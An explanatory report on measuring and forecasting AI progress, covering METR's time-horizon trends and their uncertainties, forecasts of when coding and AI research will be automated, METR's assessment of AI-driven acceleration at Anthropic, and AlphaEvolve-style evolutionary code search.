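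Some of this speed comes from METR's choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But growth since 2023 was faster than the seven-month average on both sets, so the change of tasks can't fully explain it.

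A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and assign the rewards. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly once it makes up a sizable fraction of their computing budgets.

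By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and, on the same day, a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that passes nearly every task might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and a test with no task over 30 hours can't show which.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks and added them in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length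 of task they can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. So the slowdown that the forum post predicted hadn't appeared in METR's trend by November, though the post's forecast runs through 2027.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work like this because it is unclear what counts as success or the outcome isn't known for a long time.

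Press accounts of the test-design results are confusing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the summary of Faisal's article says that "no model cleared the bar". Yet both articles also quote METR's rating of a recent Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's own phrase deserves more weight than a journalist's summary, and it means that one model narrowly cleared the bar. The reports are compatible if the bar was lower than what METR would need before using a test. If so, the models improved a good deal in a year but still produced no tests that METR wanted to use.

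The 3.6-month doubling time applies only to work that a computer can check, because there are too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time for those. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on judgment tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Extending the trend to the end of 2027

If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

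$$H = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}.$$

This projection starts at 16 hours, the top of the range that METR's old tasks could measure reliably, in March 2026. If task length doubles every seven months, it will double three times by December 2027, 21 months later, and reach 128 hours, or about three 40-hour work weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 5.8 times and reach about 910 hours, or over five months of work.

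The work-week reading from November 2026 gives a newer starting point of 40 hours, with only 13 months to go.

| Starting point | December 2027, doubling every 7 months | December 2027, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in March 2026 | 128 hours | about 910 hours |
| 40 hours in November 2026 | about 145 hours | about 490 hours |

The newer reading of 40 hours in November raises the slow projection slightly and cuts the fast one almost in half. At a 3.6-month doubling time, 16 hours in March would have grown to about 75 hours by November. Growing from 16 to 40 hours in eight months means doubling about every six months, which is much closer to the old trend than to the new one.

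This is weak evidence of a slowdown, though, because the two readings come from different sets of tasks, the earlier one was at the edge of what METR could measure, and "about a work week" is a round number. Dating the newer reading from the model's release, which came before METR's report, would also be more accurate, and would raise the fast projection by about 21% for each month between the two. Still, two reasonable ways of drawing the same trend give answers that differ by a factor of nearly two, and the choice of doubling time changes the answer even more.

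All of these are 50% horizons. If the curve keeps the shape it had in the example above, with a $\beta$ of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 490 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 49 hours. An agent that finishes a three-month task half the time would then have an 80% chance of finishing one that takes a little over a week.

People often use the trend in reverse, to predict when a model will be able to finish tasks of a given length. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach a month of human work (about 170 hours) around July 2027 on the fast trend and in early 2028 on the slow one.

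### How far the measurements could be off

The trend would be misleading if human time were a bad guide to how hard a task is for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

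GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so models crossed almost the entire easy stretch during the years when METR's line got steeper. Some of the growth in those years was probably less impressive than it looked. But the horizon kept rising quickly afterwards, from one hour to more than five in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which is a doubling roughly every four months. Those are only two noisy readings, but Fithian's flat stretch can't explain the growth between them.

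The human times may also be wrong. METR treats them as exact, though some are based on one or two attempts and others on an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all slower or all faster than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

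An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. It does change the date when the horizon reaches a given length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date when the horizon reaches a month of human work by about four months in either direction on the fast trend, and about eight months on the slow one.

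It isn't clear whether METR's horizons are too short or too long. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if three people try a task and only the quickest finishes, the recorded time is too short. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's analysis from March found errors that make horizons too long. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably rank that high because somebody overestimated how long they take. Correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

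METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on details of the analysis. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were now better. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. METR suspects that the model is just unusually good at a handful of optimization tasks. Memorized answers could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

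The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Their times would be shorter than an ordinary professional's, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

The 80% horizons are less well supported. Most of the alternative curves that METR tried would raise them, in some cases to double the published values. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, argues instead that the published values are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it. GPT-5's results fit the premise that difficulty varies, since it failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon. The tenfold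 figure is much less certain. The reanalysis estimates that even an error that large would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, as long as the growth rate stays the same.

According to the same reanalysis, METR's data aren't enough to determine which kind of growth curve is right. METR defends the exponential, which fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity by a particular date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. That is a good reason not to guess where the ceiling is, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling before the end of 2027.

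### Test tasks and everyday work

METR admits that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In a January 2026 note on the measurements' limitations (METR, 2026), one of the time horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

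*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quantifies the difference using data OpenAI and Google released on AI's performance on their own employees' work. Faisal reports that the resulting 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, for the same models.

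Those extrapolated horizons are estimates converted from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR did not measure them. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, an older model, was a little over an hour. That horizon is still about four times OpenAI's internal figure and seven times Google's, so some gap remains without the conversion, but the largest ratios depend on it.

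Another objection, which Naam answers in an addendum, concerns impossible tasks. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests, but employees sometimes ask for things that no agent could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Such requests reduce the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If 15% of requests were impossible whatever their length, it would have to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. By METR's formula, it could do that only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. Its 80% horizon would therefore fall by a factor of ten, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to between six and seven hours.

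So a huge gap at 80% doesn't necessarily mean that agents are far less capable at work than in tests. The reason for the gap may hardly matter to an employer, because a manager who can't tell in advance which requests are hopeless has to check the agent's work either way.

OpenAI's own accounts are mixed. In September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents' performance remains uneven. According to Newsroom America, it found that OpenAI's models do less well on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Both accounts can be true, because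 an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than one time in five at tasks that take half an hour.

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. For forecasts, this slower growth matters more than the ratios. If everyday work lagged behind METR's tests by a constant factor of 33, forecasters could just add a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the fast rate. If the gap keeps widening, no fixed delay will turn METR's trend into dates for ordinary software work. Four months of data from one company can't establish this trend, partly because the work was changing. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If employees hand over harder jobs whenever the agents improve, the measured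 success rate could stay flat while the agents get better.

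## When do forecasters expect software development to be automated, and why?

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend to a date for automation only after choosing the level of capability that automation requires. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the AI Futures Project, one reason was that he had lowered the capability he thought was required. He had thought an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to cut that to one year. He also estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, and at that rate the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

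### What counts as automated

Wide use of coding agents is the lowest threshold people have in mind, and the JetBrains survey showed that professional developers had already passed it by mid-2026.

Automating coding is a much higher bar. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the company that has it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People might still decide which programs and experiments are worth pursuing.

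Automating AI research also replaces the human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI. It also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

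The forecasts for coding and research are about leading AI companies. A billing firm could still be resolving legal questions about agents long after one of those companies had an Automated Coder. The forecasts are also hard to score, because their definitions depend on what a company would prefer in a situation it will probably never face.

### From a trend to a date

Solved for time, the doubling formula used for time horizons gives the wait until a quantity with doubling time $d$ grows from $X_0$ to a threshold $X^*$:

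$$m = d \log_2\left(\frac{X^*}{X_0}\right) \text{ months.}$$

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project applied this to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It first subtracted one from the uplift, so that tools that give no speedup count as zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from one to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

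Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Input changed | Date for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months instead of five | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

The largest differences come from estimates of how much AI helps programmers now. The figure of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff gave in an April survey. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the results from a METR trial, and METR itself thinks those results are too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure.

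Surveys have the opposite problem. Anthropic's figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. The AI Futures Project answers that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much. That is fair, but such a bias would still distort the starting point.

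A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that a speed-up, however large, shows that AI helps programmers but not that a company could do without them. The size of the speed-up does limit how much work is left for people. If they still had to do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, coding could be at most ten times as fast, so an uplift of 20 means that at most a twentieth of the original work is left for them. This only partly answers the objection, because a company might be unable to manage without that twentieth.

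The formula also leaves out feedback, in which better AI does more of the research and so speeds up progress. Suppose an AI needs another 24 months of progress at the old pace to reach some threshold. If progress is now twice as fast and stays that way, the AI reaches the threshold in 12 months. If the pace also doubles with every 12 months' worth of progress at the old pace, it gets there in six and a half. Whether a forecast includes feedback can therefore affect the predicted date more than any measurement does.

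Forecasters usually account for uncertainty by giving each input a range and running the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. They then report the date by which half the runs have crossed the threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November, most outside forecasters had to guess whether this feedback had begun. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on far more access than outsiders normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

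METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

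Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

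The public can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. For now, outsiders have one noisy index and the judgment of people who saw more. That judgment deserves some weight, since METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed what kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

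Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both estimates come from Anthropic's data, so neither independently confirms the other.

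Some of the doubts are about the shape of the graph. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of forum comments, redrew it on the assumption that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. Excluding that one-time jump, progress afterwards was 1.63 to 1.69 times as fast as before, depending on when the new trend starts. dprkay also noted that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor. But dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate, which would mean it is still accelerating.

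### Why a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up for researchers

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If speed-ups from different causes multiply, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its part is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74.$$

Simply taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end, so METR's uncertainty about the total affects the result far more than the method of dividing it.

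A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if better methods normally account for between half and two thirds of progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times.

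Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

With no extra computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and notes that staff informally report a factor of about 12.

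The agreement is interesting, but the equal weights are a convenient assumption. If labor had a weight of two thirds, the range would fall from 4–9 to 2.8–5.2. Kwa (2026), also at METR, offers less dramatic evidence, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues disagreed with even this conditional inference.

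By Cotra's formula, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Some well-informed people expected roughly this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected overall progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had also privately estimated a labor speed-up of 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project. If METR is right, that estimate was probably several times too low.

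### The November forecasts

METR's assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days later. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the most aggressive, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

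They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but doesn't increase |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff can judge their own speed-up |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks yield as steadily as the earlier ones |
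| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the one before |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can drive runaway progress |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 | Both the model and the 1.7-fold estimate are right |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so a researcher who chooses better ones learns more from the same amount of it. The forecasters estimate how good AI's research taste is now and how fast it improves as models become more capable, then extrapolate to when it will match that of the best human researchers. This gives July and September, one with uncertainty in the inputs and one without, but it's unclear from the summary of results which is which. The method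 already assumes the faster recent pace of progress, so the date would be too early if that pace is temporary and too late if further automation speeds progress up.

In preliminary results that the AI Futures Project mentioned in August, P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks that test research taste. This is some evidence that AI's taste is improving quickly, but the tasks had verifiable answers. A researcher deciding what to try on a new model may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

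The labor uplift method gives the latest date, mid-2028. It has the survey problems described above, and if staff exaggerate, that date could be too early. Lifland and colleagues think it could also be too late, because an exponential curve leaves out the feedback from automation.

One method extrapolates from a graph Anthropic published, which shows how the shares of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation have changed over time. The method extends those shares until AI can do the work of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Such extrapolations could predict full automation too early, because if companies automate the easiest tasks first, the last tenth of the tasks could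 take much longer than the tenth before it.

The method based on the capabilities index starts from the observation that each recent point must have increased research speed more than earlier points did, and extends that growth in a straight line. This gives December 2027 if the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since, which makes the recent growth steeper. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can speed up further software improvements without many more chips. That condition is a large part of what forecasters disagree about, so the date adds little for anyone who doubts it.

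The February 2027 date comes from the AI Futures Project's full model, which simulates how automation feeds back into research. The forecasters kept its existing inputs and discarded every run in which AI wasn't speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Very few runs can have remained, because even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%, or fewer than 400 runs out of 10,000.

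An outcome this improbable under the model may mean that an unlikely thing happened, that METR's estimate is too high, or that the model is wrong. Filtering assumes the first. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but came to no strong conclusions. February also looks too early because, in the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, whereas METR found that in October it still couldn't contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, which implies slower growth than in most surviving runs.

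The six methods that point to 2027 or 2028 are not independent, because most of them use METR's assessment, Anthropic's data or both. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three other methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. Less than three months later, one report shifted all the estimates. It also led the AI Futures Project to revise its comparison of reality with its AI 2027 scenario. In August the project had judged progress to be 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but in November it judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of schedule.

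### Later dates and a different account from Google

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who thought slow adoption was a sign that the tools still lacked something, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

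In May 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance in *Automating AI Research* of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028, meaning an AI that could plausibly build its own successor. That milestone is easier to recognize than one that depends on whom a company would hypothetically prefer to fire. Clark expected a small-scale demonstration within a year or two.

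Clark's case rests on many benchmarks for separate tasks in AI research. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where it must improve small models with further training. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams made.

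The essay mainly argues that AI research is mostly engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. In May, Clark thought that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to, because such ideas are rare and progress continues between them. That inability would slow automated research but not prevent it.

A model that a METR researcher published in February 2026 gave a much later median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Its date differs from the November forecasts partly because it came out nine months before METR reported the acceleration. Its threshold is also slightly different, because AI could do better than a human team before it could do 99% of that team's tasks.

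Google DeepMind's account of its own work is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. In October 2026, the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

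The 88% figure is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, because a programmer who steers ten agents at once is involved in every change but may still get far more done than before. According to METR, Anthropic's AI wasn't doing the most important work alone either. The steady index is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Perhaps Google DeepMind gets less out of its agents than Anthropic does, or the two indexes measure different abilities. The companies could also be explaining similar events differently, with one attributing an above-trend model to automation and the other to spending.

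Then, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance its successors. His claim doesn't strictly contradict the October report. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help could be keeping progress steady, and a company can also release models more often in smaller steps. Still, the two statements give different impressions, and it is hard to know which to believe without the underlying data.

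### Where the forecasters part ways

The size of the present speed-up affects the forecasts more than any detail of the forecasting models, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both the view that little has changed and the expectation of full automation within a year. The cause of the speed-up matters nearly as much. Extending the new trend is a mistake if most of the gain came from hiring or a one-time jump to larger AI models, but if AI produced the gain, the next generation of models should add to it.

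According to Cotra, each improvement takes more work to find than the last, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress. Cotra thinks AI's contribution could grow fast enough for progress to compound extremely quickly. Someone who sees scarce computing power for experiments as a bigger constraint would expect slower progress, because a researcher who works ten times as fast may only spend more time waiting for results.

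Forecasters also differ over how far success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of the job. Redwood Research had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's test suite, but found they were about 20 times as long. It thought horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies were a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam's later analysis found a much larger gap that was widening. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

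The November dates assume that nobody substantially slows down on purpose. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, Dario Amodei publicly urged the industry to do this. If companies took that advice and 2027 ended without a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would be very hard to tell whether the forecasters had been wrong.

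## Where has repeated code improvement by AI worked?

AI has improved code over hundreds or thousands of rounds with little help, mostly on work that a computer can check. The clearest examples are a search system at Google, a compiler that a team of agents wrote in two weeks, and the translation of half a million lines of code into another programming language.

In all three cases, the goal was measurable, the checker was fast and cheap to run compared with the value of the result, the AI could make many attempts, and people could easily undo a bad change. Speeding up the billing firm's slow revenue report meets these conditions if the agent works on a copy of the program. The agent can time the report in seconds, try 100 versions overnight and throw away 99 of them. Testing whether friendlier payment reminders make customers pay sooner doesn't meet all the conditions. The firm can measure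 the result, but each attempt takes about a month, and it can't take back a letter that has annoyed someone.

### How evolutionary code search works

A loop that keeps only the best version so far can get stuck. Suppose one version of the revenue report fetches all the invoices at once and takes nine seconds, while another reuses last year's stored totals and takes 12 seconds. The loop discards the slower version, although combining the two ideas might give a two-second report. Evolutionary code search instead keeps a pool of programs and uses a language model to make new ones from them.

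The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. A person supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

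1. Pick a "parent" program from the pool, plus some other programs as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the person has provided.
3. Ask a language model for changes to the parent. The original system used a fast model to produce many ideas and a slower, more capable one to produce occasional better ones.
4. Run the new program through the evaluator. Easy tests can come first, so that hopeless programs fail before they reach the expensive ones.
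5. Add the new program and its scores to the pool.

If the system always picked the highest scorers, the pool would soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods that prevent this. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Island models split the pool into groups that evolve mostly separately. The pool seems to help, because the model did worse on both problems Novikov and colleagues tried when they gave it the same starting program every time instead of programs from the pool.

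Repeated improvement can work even when each check takes a lot of computing time. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of model outputs and needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of outputs, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single program.

### What AlphaEvolve has improved

Google's data centers use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processor is idle, so the idle half goes to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula for ranking the machines. If a job would take up a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the formula it found is

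$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Borg favors the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of its free processor capacity and half of its free memory. It scores about −9 if the job would use 10% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, mainly because $m/c$ is 8. The formula therefore gives lower scores to unbalanced placements, which can leave one resource unusable because too little of the other remains.

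Novikov and colleagues scored candidate formulas in a simulator that used records of past workloads, then tested the best one on recent data not used in the search. In use, that formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A bad formula couldn't have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg removes those machines before the formula ranks the rest.

AlphaEvolve also helped speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It found better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. The multiplication code became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code took up about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that. Novikov and colleagues called the gains from AlphaEvolve improving the systems it depends on "moderate" and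 said each cycle of improvement takes months.

Some results were less useful than they sound. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits, but Google's other design tools found the same improvement independently.

Google has since used the system more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, the system is now a regular tool in designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%. Google chose these examples to promote the system,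 so they don't show how often it fails.

Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

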